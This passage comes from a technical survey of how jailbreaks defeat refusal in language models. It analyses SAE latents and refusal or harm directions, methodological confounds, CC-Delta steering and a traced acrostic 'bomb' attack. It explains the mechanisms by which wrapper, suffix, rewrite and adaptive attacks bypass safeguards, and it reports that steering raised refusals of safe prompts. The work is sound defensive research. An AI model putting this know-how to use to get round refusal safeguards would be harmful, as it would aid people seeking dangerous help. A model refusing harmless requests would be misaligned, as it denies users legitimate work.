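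Taking the maximum over tokens avoids this dilution. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it partly to reduce the influence of length. However, a longer prompt has more tokens that could produce a high value. A suffix attack cannot lower the maximum over the user's message, because later text cannot change the activations on the request. Comparing the same tokens in both prompts is safer, and is possible for wrapper and suffix attacks but not for rewrites.

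Length can also differ between whole datasets. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, the harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8. Length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.654, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). Shuffling the labels at random can show that the two groups differ, but not whether length is the reason, so the study shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length. Length was less predictive in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), where a length-only classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.62, even though some attacks were five times longer than the other prompts. Another option is to match the lengths beforehand, as *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did for two sets of prompts.

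Arditi and colleagues controlled for length in a test of a suffix attack, though they measured the refusal direction rather than latents. They ran a small Qwen chat model on 128 harmful instructions, each in three versions: plain, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activation at the last token stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction after the random suffix, but after the adversarial suffix the alignment fell to about the level of harmless instructions. At least for the one suffix and model they tested, the drop therefore depends on the suffix's content and not just its length. The equivalent control for a wrapper would be neutral text of the same length that moves the request equally far from the start of the prompt.

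### Template wording and topic

Many wrapper attacks use a fixed template, so hundreds of jailbroken prompts can share the same sentences. Any latent that responds to one of those sentences will change consistently across the prompts, whether or not it contributes to the jailbreak.

Ma and colleagues tested how often this kind of mistake occurs, though for reasoning rather than jailbreaks. They selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text, then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the latents.

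They also explain why SAEs might favour such cues. In their simplified model, an activation is the sum of a fixed cue $v_1$ that appears in every example and a part $g$ that varies from one example to the next over $k-1$ other directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The cue needs only one latent. The varying part needs many small ones, and the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ tends to set each of them to zero. If $z_2, \dots, z_k$ are the latents for the varying part, then

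$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=2}^{k} z_j^2\Big] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

so what the code keeps of the varying part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A jailbreak template is about as fixed as a cue can be, while requests can be harmful in many ways. On this argument, a dictionary should represent the template more readily than a change in how the model represents harm. The derivation assumes an ideal dictionary, so it gives a reason to test for the problem rather than proof that it occurs. The test would be to put a few of the wrapper's words into harmless text and see whether the latent activates.

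A matched pair keeps the topic of the request fixed, but the jailbreak wrapper can add another topic. If it sets the request in a play, latents for theatre will activate. Differences in topic and wording are more likely to confound comparisons between unrelated harmful and harmless prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers trained to detect malicious prompts from a model's activations, rather than from latents, had mostly learned the phrasing of instructions and certain trigger words. The classifiers performed poorly once the researchers controlled for these patterns.

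### Successful and failed attacks

A jailbreak template that works on one request may fail on another. A study that averages over both cases partly measures what happens when the template fails and the model refuses. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), which again concerns the refusal direction, reports that the three least successful suffixes barely reduced the alignment of harmful prompts with that direction, while the three most successful reduced it strongly. An average over all six would show a moderate drop that fits neither group.

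A better test compares successful and failed jailbreaks that use the same wrapper, because the text around the request is then identical. Milder requests probably succeed more often, though, so a harm latent could be lower on the successful prompts only because those requests were less harmful. Measuring how much the latent's activation changes from the plain version of each request helps correct for this.

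Pairs that share a request are also not independent observations. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* therefore computes confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of prompts with a common source, so that ten versions of one request don't count as ten separate requests.

### Adding harmless requests

Even a careful set of matched pairs contains only harmful requests, so it cannot show whether the wrapper would have had the same effect on a harmless one. Answering that takes four prompts: a harmful and a harmless request on a similar topic, each in a plain version and in the same wrapper. For latent $k$, the part of the change that is specific to the harmful request is

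$$I_k = \big[z_k(\text{harmful, wrapped}) - z_k(\text{harmful, plain})\big] - \big[z_k(\text{harmless, wrapped}) - z_k(\text{harmless, plain})\big]$$

Here are four invented latents, with activations averaged over the request tokens.

| Invented example | Harmful, plain | Harmful, wrapped | Harmless, plain | Harmless, wrapped | $I_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 |
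| Latent B | 8.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Latent C | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Latent D | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | −4.0 |

Adding the jailbreak wrapper to the harmful request lowers latents A and B similarly. Adding it to the harmless request lowers only latent B, by the same amount as before. Latent A's pattern is what one would expect if the wrapper weakens recognition of harm. Latent B may fall because it responds to questions that come without any context. Latent C behaves like a framing latent.

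Latent D shows why $I_k$ is not enough by itself. The harmful request activates it just as strongly inside the wrapper as outside it, so recognition has not weakened. $I_k$ is negative because the wrapper makes the harmless request look more harmful, which is plausible for a wrapper that tells the model to ignore its rules.

For latent A, general damping could look like a specific effect on harm. Suppose the wrapper reduced every latent on the request tokens to three eighths of its value. Latent A would fall from 8.0 to 3.0 on the harmful request, but only from 1.0 to about 0.4 on the harmless one, because it started lower there. $I_k$ would be about −4.4, even though the wrapper damped every latent by the same proportion. A latent for the topic of the request provides a check. If a cooking latent on a question about pancakes also falls to three eighths of its value, the effect isn't specific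 to harm.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 prompts and responses that includes harmful and harmless prompts in both plain and adversarial forms. Language models wrote the adversarial prompts by revising plain ones, so the original request's tokens may not remain, and it is often impossible to compare the same tokens in both versions.

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built a set of 6,269 prompts by holding either the goal of a request or its framing fixed while varying the other. They then trained a small network to split a model's activations into one vector for the goal and another for the framing. Unlike SAE latents, these vectors are dense. For Llama 3 8B, goals explained 37% of the variance in the goal vector and framings explained 18%. In the framing vector, framings explained 22% and goals explained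 18%. The framing vector therefore contains almost as much about the goal as about the framing, though Farzam and colleagues count this as successful separation. Even a network trained to separate goal from framing mixed them, so one should not expect every SAE latent to represent only one of the two.

### How CC-Delta selects latents

Assogba and colleagues built several of these controls into CC-Delta, a method that finds latents that a jailbreak changes and adjusts them to make the model more resistant. They applied 12 attacks, six wrappers and six rewrites, to each of 808 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. Each attack had succeeded at least 30% of the time on at least one of their models.

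For training, they combined half the requests with five of the wrappers, which gave 2,020 matched pairs. Two of these wrappers give the model a role to play, two demand an additional uncensored answer, and one asks for an encyclopedia article. They used the rewrites and the sixth wrapper, which hides the request in a list of examples in a data format, only for testing.

The first step is to find the tokens of the original request inside the jailbroken prompt. Surrounding text can change how a phrase splits into tokens, so the method tolerates up to three mismatches at the edges. For each pair $i$ and latent $k$, it then averages over the $T$ request tokens in both versions and subtracts:

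$$\delta_k^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{k,t}(\text{plain}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{k,t}(\text{jailbroken})$$

The subtraction is in the opposite order to the earlier $\Delta_k$, so a positive value means the latent was less active in the jailbroken version.

Comparing latents only on the request's tokens keeps the words and the number of tokens constant. It also leaves out framing latents that activate only on the wrapper's words and refusal latents that activate only on the assistant-start tokens. Any difference must come from the text before the request.

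The next step discards latents whose difference is non-zero in more than 95% of pairs. Assogba and colleagues regard these shifts as effects of template or style, and their results got worse when they kept such latents. But the filter may also remove the most interesting harm latents. A latent that is active on nearly every harmful request will almost always change at least slightly in a new context, so the filter would discard it even if the jailbreak greatly weakened it.

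For the remaining latents, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the differences tend to be positive or negative. If five pairs have differences of 3, 2, 1, −0.5 and 0, the test drops the zero and ranks the others by size, ignoring sign, so −0.5 has rank 1 and 3 has rank 4. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 9, and the rank sum for the single negative difference is 1. With enough pairs, sums this uneven are unlikely to arise by chance.

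Their smallest dictionary has about 65,000 latents, so accepting every p-value below 0.05 could let through more than 3,000 by chance. To prevent this, they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which

$$p_{(j)} \le 0.05\,\frac{j}{m}$$

and keeps the first $j$ latents. Under the procedure's assumptions, on average no more than about 5% of these should be false discoveries. Assogba and colleagues test for rises and falls separately and keep a latent only if exactly one of the two tests is significant. They then rank the survivors by the size of the typical change relative to its spread, with a small constant $\epsilon$ for stability:

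$$R_k = \frac{|\text{median}_i\,\delta_k^{(i)}|}{\text{std}_i\,\delta_k^{(i)} + \epsilon}$$

Even with the correction, the test treats the 2,020 pairs as independent, although each request appears five times and each wrapper 404 times. A latent that responds to a single sentence in one wrapper could therefore produce 404 consistent differences. For conclusions about jailbreaks in general, the sample is closer to five wrappers than to 2,020 pairs. CC-Delta also doesn't use the model's answers during selection, so the pairs include both successful and failed attacks.

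### Steering with the selected latents

To test whether the selected latents matter, Assogba and colleagues shift them back towards their values on the plain request. If $S$ is the set of the top $n$ latents, $\bar\delta_k$ the average difference for latent $k$, $d_k$ its decoder direction and $\alpha$ the strength, the steered activation is

$$x' = x + \alpha\sum_{k \in S}\bar\delta_k\,d_k$$

They do this in one middle layer, on every token except the chat template's special markers. The sum is the same for every prompt, so they can compute it once and add it as a fixed vector. They need the dictionary only to choose that vector.

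The main comparison is with dense steering, which adds the average difference between whole activations without using a dictionary. In the table, safety is 100 minus the average score that two automatic judges gave the answers for helping with the harmful request. For each method, the table shows the safest setting that lowered scores by no more than 10 points on any of knowledge and problem solving (the MMLU benchmark), instruction following (IFEval) and fluency. The last three columns show results for PAIR, an adaptive attack in which another language model revises the request up to 20 times in response to the target model's answers.

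| Model | 12 attacks, no steering | 12 attacks, CC-Delta | 12 attacks, dense | PAIR, no steering | PAIR, CC-Delta | PAIR, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 19.4 | 25.2 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 17.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 17.3 | 36.4 | 21.1 |

CC-Delta leads in every row. On the 12 attacks, its lead over dense steering is large for Qwen, moderate for Llama and only 0.4 points for Gemma 2 9B. Dense steering did better than CC-Delta on Gemma 2 9B against the attacks used in training. PAIR remained effective against all four models at this setting. Allowing losses of up to 25 points raised CC-Delta's safety score under PAIR to between 63 and 68 for three models, but only to 34 for Gemma 2 9B.

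Pushing either method to its limit gave safety scores above 97 on the 12 attacks, but the models became useless. Under CC-Delta, Llama had a safety score of 99.3 and a fluency score of zero. Incoherent text doesn't help an attacker, so the judges count it as safe. A high safety score is therefore evidence of restored refusal only if the model still writes normally.

Assogba and colleagues tested the selection steps on Llama, where CC-Delta had its greatest advantage over dense steering. When they averaged over whole prompts instead of matched request tokens, the same gain in safety came with a greater loss of usefulness, including large losses on MMLU. Dropping the statistical tests also worsened the trade-off, and dropping both the token matching and the tests destroyed fluency. The confounds from averaging and template wording therefore affect how well steering works.

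Matching tokens did not help dense steering, where safety stopped improving as they increased the strength. They suspect that the dense vector needs information from the wrapper's tokens. The algebra of the dictionary suggests another possibility. Over matched tokens, the average dense difference is

$$\bar{x}_{\text{plain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{jailbroken}} = \sum_{k=1}^{M}\bar\delta_k\,d_k + (\bar{e}_{\text{plain}} - \bar{e}_{\text{jailbroken}})$$

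CC-Delta uses only a selected part of this sum. The dense vector also includes all the near-universal shifts and all the inconsistent ones, which could obscure the useful shifts.

Effective steering often required tens to hundreds of latents. It mainly harmed instruction following, which declined roughly linearly as safety rose. At the 10-point limit, the four models lost between 6.8 and 9.4 points on IFEval but less than 3 on MMLU. This fits the idea of competing objectives from *Jailbroken*, since the wrappers work by giving the model elaborate instructions. But it also suggests that safety may have improved because steering makes the model worse at following complicated instructions in general, including those in a jailbreak.

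The same problem affects the results on new attacks. CC-Delta beat dense steering on all four models against attacks not used in training, including rewrites that share no text with the training wrappers. Assogba and colleagues take its success on these attacks and on PAIR as a sign that the latents reflect the jailbreak mechanism rather than surface formatting, but a vector that made the model less compliant in general would also help against new attacks.

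### Steering a single refusal latent

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) took a simpler approach. They trained an SAE on layer 6 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and recorded which latents were active while the model refused one dangerous request. Fewer than 100 latents were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They fixed candidates from this group at a high value, measured refusals on 250 prompts, and chose the latent with the strongest and most consistent effect. The table gives percentages for the model with this latent fixed at 10 or 12.

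| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The higher value also reduced the average success of a multi-turn attack from 55.9% to 32.6%. But the steered model got more knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics questions wrong. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers to these questions, and on MMLU it chose option C much too often. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off, with its MMLU score falling from 68.0% to 59.1%.

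In a control experiment, fixing a latent related to Western philosophy at high values sometimes reduced accuracy even further. The damage therefore seems to come largely from holding a latent at an unnatural value on every token, so it gives little reason to think refusal and mathematics share a mechanism.

Assogba and colleagues attribute poor results in earlier work to choosing only a handful of latents and trusting their written descriptions. The criticism about descriptions doesn't apply to O'Brien and colleagues, who chose their latent by its effect on refusals. Choosing too few latents may explain their poor results, but the two studies also differ in model, dictionary, layer and kind of intervention. A fair test would compare steering one latent with steering a hundred in the same model, with the same total change to the activations.

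### What the shifted latents encode

CC-Delta shows that the latents it selects influence whether the model complies, but it does not show whether they encode harm, refusal or framing, because shifting any of these could make the model refuse more often.

A further test gives slight evidence against the view that the latents represent only harm or refusal. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, compliance fell more slowly than instruction following or fluency as safety rose. Strengthening harm or refusal latents on every prompt should have made refusals of these prompts common.

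All 25 top-ranked latents for Llama were less active in the jailbroken prompts, and 19 were never active on the request tokens there. This seems to support the idea that jailbreaks weaken the model's recognition of harm, but few of the latents' descriptions have an obvious connection with harm. The top latent is described as responding to legal limits on free speech, and others to Java code or circular shapes. Four have no recorded activations to base a description on.

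The average activations on plain requests are also oddly similar, falling between 10.7 and 11.0 for 20 of the 25 latents. Twenty unrelated concepts are unlikely to produce such similar values, so the latents may share a technical cause, such as a common activation threshold or the request's position near the start of the plain prompt. Repeating the selection with harmless requests in the same five wrappers would show which of these drops are related to harm.

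## When recognition of harm weakens

The simplest explanation of a jailbreak is that the model no longer recognises the request as harmful and so does not refuse it. For this to be true, the model must represent the jailbroken request as less harmful than the plain one, and that difference must cause it to comply. Comparing activations across matched pairs of plain and jailbroken requests can support the first claim. The second requires an intervention that restores only the representation of harm and brings the refusal back.

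The two studies that argue most directly for this explanation both measured single directions rather than latents.

### A harmfulness direction at the end of the prompt

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 25 kinds of jailbreak on four chat models, with 352 harmful prompts. To find out whether different jailbreaks have anything in common, they first took one kind and averaged the difference between activations on the jailbroken and plain versions of the same requests. Steering a model with the resulting vector also made other kinds of jailbreak less effective, even those with quite different content.

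This suggested a shared mechanism, and they tested whether it was reduced recognition of harm. They built a harmfulness vector from activations at the token that ends the instruction, subtracting the average for harmless questions from the average for harmful ones. A variant used all tokens. Activations on jailbroken prompts had lower cosine similarity to this vector than activations on the plain versions.

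However, the size of the fall in similarity poorly predicted how often an attack succeeded. If jailbreaks worked by making requests seem less harmful, the most successful attacks should show the largest falls, unless the model complies below some threshold and any further fall makes no difference. But an attack that lowers the similarity and still fails shows that the fall is not enough. The conference version, published under the same title (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), concludes that effective jailbreaks "noticeably reduce a model's perception of prompt harmfulness". That can be true even if many ineffective jailbreaks also lower the similarity.

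An activation's cosine similarity to the harmfulness vector can also fall while its component along that vector stays the same. For example, an activation of length 10 with a component of 6 along the vector has a similarity of 0.6. If a wrapper adds unrelated content that stretches the activation to length 15, the similarity drops to 0.4, although the component is still 6. This dilution may still affect the model, because the model rescales activations before each block processes them. But it would be a side effect of adding text, and a harmless wrapper of the same length could also produce it.

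### One direction behind many attacks

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that most attacks work by removing a single "refusal feature". They argue that this feature also predicts whether a request is harmful, and that removing it makes malicious prompts look more benign to the model. The feature is a direction rather than a latent, and they computed it much as Arditi and colleagues did, from 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions, at the last token of the user's turn.

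They attacked the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B in four ways: with an optimised suffix, with PAIR, with a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts, and with a fixed set of handwritten templates. For each attack $A$, they kept the set $D_A$ of requests on which it succeeded and computed the average shift in the last token's activation:

$$s_A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{p \in D_A}\Big[x^{(l)}(A(p)) - x^{(l)}(p)\Big]$$

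If an attack only removed the refusal feature $r$, this shift would point exactly opposite to $r$. For all four attacks, the cosine similarity between $s_A$ and $-r$ was well above a random baseline but far from 1, since the scale of the charts ends near 0.5 for Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 for Gemma. The squared cosine is the share of the shift's squared length that lies along $-r$, so a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter. Most of the change these attacks cause in Llama and Mistral is therefore in other directions. The shift is averaged only over successful attacks, so it doesn't show whether the same change occurs when an attack fails and the model refuses.

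Yu and colleagues then tested whether the attacks depend on this shift. They ran the successful jailbreaks again, but reset the component along $r$ to its average value $\bar r_{\text{plain}}$ on the plain harmful requests:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x + \bar r_{\text{plain}}$$

Here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Attack success fell sharply for every attack and model, and the quality of the models' text did not decline. This is good evidence that the attacks succeed only while the component is low. But adding such a direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so resetting the component may force a refusal regardless of what the attack did to the model's recognition of harm. Applying the same reset to harmless requests in the same templates would show how much of the effect is specific to harm.

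Their defence gives some evidence about what the direction does not capture. They fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests while removing the direction from the activations, and compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. "Direction removed" means the attacker edits the activations instead of the prompt.

| Model and attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the direction removed |
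|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, suffix | 27.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, direction removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, suffix | 63.5 | 57.5 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, direction removed | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B, suffix | 61.4 | 54.7 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 7B, PAIR | 38.4 | 29.5 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 7B, direction removed | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

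After this training, the models refused most harmful requests even without the direction, so they must have used other information. Some of that information may be an artefact of the training, which removed the direction only from harmful requests. A model could therefore learn to refuse whenever its activations show traces of the removal. Ordinary suffix and PAIR prompts don't produce these traces, so the lower success of those attacks is better evidence that the models can recognise harm by other means.

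Some suffix attacks still worked on the retrained Llama. Yu and colleagues noticed that these often made the model switch to another language or to very colloquial English, unlike the instructions used to compute the direction. They acknowledge that the refusal feature does not account for every attack.

### What a fall at the last token can mean

Both studies interpret a drop along a harmful-minus-harmless direction as a loss of harm recognition, while other papers interpret the same kind of drop as a loss of refusal. For example, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that similarity to the refusal direction drops at the last token of adversarial prompts, and concludes that jailbreaks inhibit refusal. The measurement cannot show which interpretation is correct.

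A little algebra shows why. Suppose that, at the last token, a plain harmful request adds two vectors to the activation: $h$ for recognising harm and $f$ for preparing a refusal. A harmless request adds neither. The difference between the averages is then $r = h + f$. If a jailbreak removes $f$ and leaves $h$ untouched, and the two vectors are at right angles, the component along $r$ falls by the fraction

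$$\frac{\|f\|^2}{\|h\|^2 + \|f\|^2}$$

If $f$ is three times as long as $h$, this is 90%. The model would seem to have almost stopped recognising the harm, although its recognition had not changed.

Whether real activations look like this depends on the token and layer at which one measures them. Zhao and colleagues class both studies as using the final input token. In their own measurements, activations at that token group mainly by refusal. On Llama 2, their harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1, compared with 0.57 between activations on refused instructions and the refusal direction. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this gap by suppressing refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

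Adding a direction and watching for refusals also cannot show whether the direction represents harm or refusal. Ball and colleagues found that adding their harmfulness vector made models refuse harmless questions, but a pure refusal direction would do the same. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, the model refused 94% of harmless instructions when they added their harmfulness direction and 100% when they added their refusal direction. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a similar problem in a small Qwen model under an attack that supplies the beginning of the answer. The best settings for adding a harm direction restored refusal on 71–83% of harmful requests but also produced refusals on 40–50% of harmless ones. A direction that represents harm should have this side effect, because adding it makes every request look harmful to the model.

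A better test is to ask the model for its judgement in a form where recognising harm and refusing lead to different answers. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. On harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This shows that a change along the refusal direction can affect refusal without a matching change in the model's stated judgement. It does not prove that the direction carries no information about harm, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal.

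A suffix cannot weaken harm latents on the request tokens because those tokens come before it. The drop that Yu and colleagues measured under suffix attacks must therefore arise at later tokens, either because information about harm does not reach the last token or because it does but no refusal follows.

An optimised suffix also makes a harmful request look unusual, rather than simply making it resemble a harmless one. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a data point is given the normal spread of the data. The median distance was 2.7 for both ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, but 7.1 for prompts with an optimised suffix. If the suffix had only moved harmful prompts into the harmless group, their median distance should also have been about 2.7.

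### Three ways harm can go unrecognised

Some jailbreaks may still weaken recognition of harm, and they could do so at different points. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a chain of latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Latents for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, feed more general latents for harmful requests, which feed refusal latents. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns the particular dangers in pretraining and that later training connects them to the general latents. One piece of evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal latents.

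One possibility is that the harmful words activate the early latents as usual, but something else in the prompt suppresses the general harm latent. This could happen in a wrapper attack, because the prompt still contains the request's original words. Swain and Dutta's proposal about story latents is one example. Assogba and colleagues found latents that were less active on unchanged request tokens, and these could be further examples if any of them are harm latents.

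In a rewrite attack, the harm latent may be inactive because the new words no longer activate it, without anything suppressing it. Persuasion is a plausible case, since it is the only attack for which Zhao and colleagues sometimes found that the model represented the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the harm latents found by Yeo and colleagues often correspond to dangerous trigger words. Such a latent will stop activating when the word is removed, even if the model still recognises the harm in some other way. The fall that Yeo and colleagues measured in Gemma's harm latents may therefore reflect missing trigger words rather than weaker recognition of harm.

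Finally, the prompt may split the harmful request into pieces that the model never puts together. No latent for the harmful subject becomes active, so the prompt doesn't need to suppress one or replace familiar wording. The best evidence comes from an acrostic.

### An acrostic the model does not read

The jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of several unrelated words. The user asks the model to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spell. Claude 3.5 Haiku spells out the word and begins to comply, then stops and refuses.

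To see what happened inside the model, the researchers used a transcoder with 30 million latents across all layers. They used it to build attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly the latents active on one prompt influence one another and the next token. Because the graphs describe an approximation of the model, the researchers checked important steps by changing latents in the model itself.

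In the graph for a plain question about making a bomb, latents for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate latents for making a bomb. These activate latents for dangerous weapon requests, then latents for harmful requests and refusal, which promote "I" as the first word of a refusal.

The first link in this chain is missing on the acrostic because no latent represents the whole word before the model spells it. The model handles each letter separately. One group of latents extracts the first word's initial and promotes outputs that start with that letter, and other groups do the same for the remaining words. Their effects add up at the output, making the correct spelling the most likely. The model also gave misspellings a probability of about 10%, which fits a process that never retrieves the whole word.

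This explains why the model does not refuse at once, but not why it continues after writing the word. Lindsey and colleagues found two latents on that token that plausibly relate to harm or refusal, but their activations were only about 30% and 10% of their peaks on the plain question. Latents for bombs and for a request for instructions were active, but the latents for *making* a bomb were not. They hypothesize that attention had not yet combined the two parts of the request.

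They tested this by activating one of the latents for making a bomb on the token where the model had just written the word "bomb". They set it to ten times the value it later reached in the answer. Latents for harmful requests became active, and the model could then refuse immediately. As a control, they activated early latents for the word "bomb" in general. At the strengths they tried, these raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to 6% but never made it the most likely outcome. So the subject alone was not enough, and the model also needed to connect it to the request. The first result calls for caution because the tenfold strength is far outside the latent's normal range in this answer.

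Once the model had restated the request in its own words, two latents for bomb-making rose to about 80% of their activation on the plain question. Within a few words, the model had begun to recognise the harm but was still unlikely to act on it immediately, with only about a 5% probability of starting a refusal with "I". It usually finished the sentence first, and starting a new one then made a refusal more likely.

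This is one prompt on one model, and with small changes to its wording, the model was very likely to refuse earlier. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graphs include only active latents, so they cannot directly show why a harm latent stayed inactive, and they don't explain how the attention patterns arise. The injection experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the missing link in the graph.

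### Telling the three cases apart

A harm latent can have an activation of zero in all three cases. To separate them, one has to look at what feeds the latent. In a JumpReLU dictionary, latent $k$ is active only if its input $a_k$ exceeds a threshold $\theta_k$. With the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations held fixed, that input is a sum of contributions $c_{jk}$ from earlier latents $j$, plus a term $\epsilon_k$ for constants and reconstruction error:

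$$z_k = \begin{cases} a_k & \text{if } a_k > \theta_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad a_k = \sum_j c_{jk} + \epsilon_k$$

The numbers below are invented, with $\theta_k = 2$ and $\epsilon_k = 0$.

| Invented example | Contribution from latents for the harmful subject | Contribution from suppressing latents | Total input | Harm latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
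| Harm latent held down | 8 | −7 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewritten text no longer activates it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm never assembled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only a suppressed latent has a large positive contribution and a large negative one that cancels it. Switching off the latents that suppress it should make it active again on the same prompt, but should have no effect in the other two cases.

A rewritten request and an unassembled one look similar in the table, but they should differ in which other latents are active. A rewrite should activate latents for the meaning of its new wording, such as a school nutrition class. An acrostic should activate latents for letters and initials but none for the word they spell. Putting the original harmful words back into a rewrite, with the persuasive story unchanged, should reactivate the harm latent. If the latent stays inactive, the story must be suppressing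 it or keeping attention from carrying the relevant information. Blocked attention would look like missing input in the table, so distinguishing the two requires a separate experiment that restores the attention pattern from the plain request.

When a request is split into pieces, one could have the model write out the decoded request before answering. The harm latent should then become active on the model's own text, as the latents for making a bomb did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This would probably not work for a persuasive rewrite, because the model would repeat the innocent description and the harm latent's activation would stay low.

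## When harm is recognised but refusal fails

A model may also comply with a request that it still represents as harmful. In this case, the harm latents respond about as strongly to the jailbroken request as to the plain one, and the change appears later, in the refusal latents. The best latent-level evidence comes from Yeo and colleagues. Most of the other evidence comes from single directions or attention heads, which can show that a model can recognise harm without refusing, but not which latents are involved.

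### Refusal latents fall further than harm latents

Yeo and colleagues used the adversarial harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, which are harmful requests reworded to look innocent. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B each complied with about 70% of them. To get a plain version of each request, the researchers asked GPT-4o to paraphrase the prompt so that it kept its meaning but was clearly harmful.

Gemma refused only 38% of these explicit versions, and Llama 42%. Yeo and colleagues kept only the refused ones, since a jailbreak can't remove a refusal if the model didn't refuse in the first place. Their results therefore cover a minority of the requests, those where refusal depends on the wording.

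For each pair, they took the activation $A$ of a group of latents and computed the relative fall:

$$\frac{A(\text{explicit}) - A(\text{adversarial})}{A(\text{explicit})}$$

The refusal latents were the ones shared by all seven harm categories. The harm latents were the most influential ones for each prompt, chosen separately for each prompt and excluding the refusal latents.

| Model | Attack | Fall in refusal latents | Fall in harm latents |
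|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | succeeded | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | failed | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | succeeded | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | failed | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Refusal latents are almost certain to fall somewhat under successful attacks, because the model refuses one version of the request and answers the other. The harm latents are more informative. In Llama, they barely changed whether or not the attack worked, as one would expect if the model still recognises harm but fails to refuse. In Gemma, they lost about half their activation under successful attacks, but they also lost 0.30 under failed attacks, so a fall of that size is not enough to stop Gemma refusing. Compared with failed attacks, successful ones lowered Gemma's refusal latents by a further 0.55 and its harm latents by only a further 0.19.

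The falls in the harm latents are probably too large, for two reasons. GPT-4o was told to make the request clearly harmful, and its paraphrases sometimes add words such as "illegally" or "dangerous" that a user might not have written. The selection method also needs a prompt the model refuses, so Yeo and colleagues presumably chose the harm latents using the explicit versions. Latents chosen for their influence on one prompt tend to be less active on any other, even a harmless paraphrase. Both problems affect failed attacks too, so the difference between failed and successful attacks is more reliable than either figure alone.

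### Why Gemma and Llama differ

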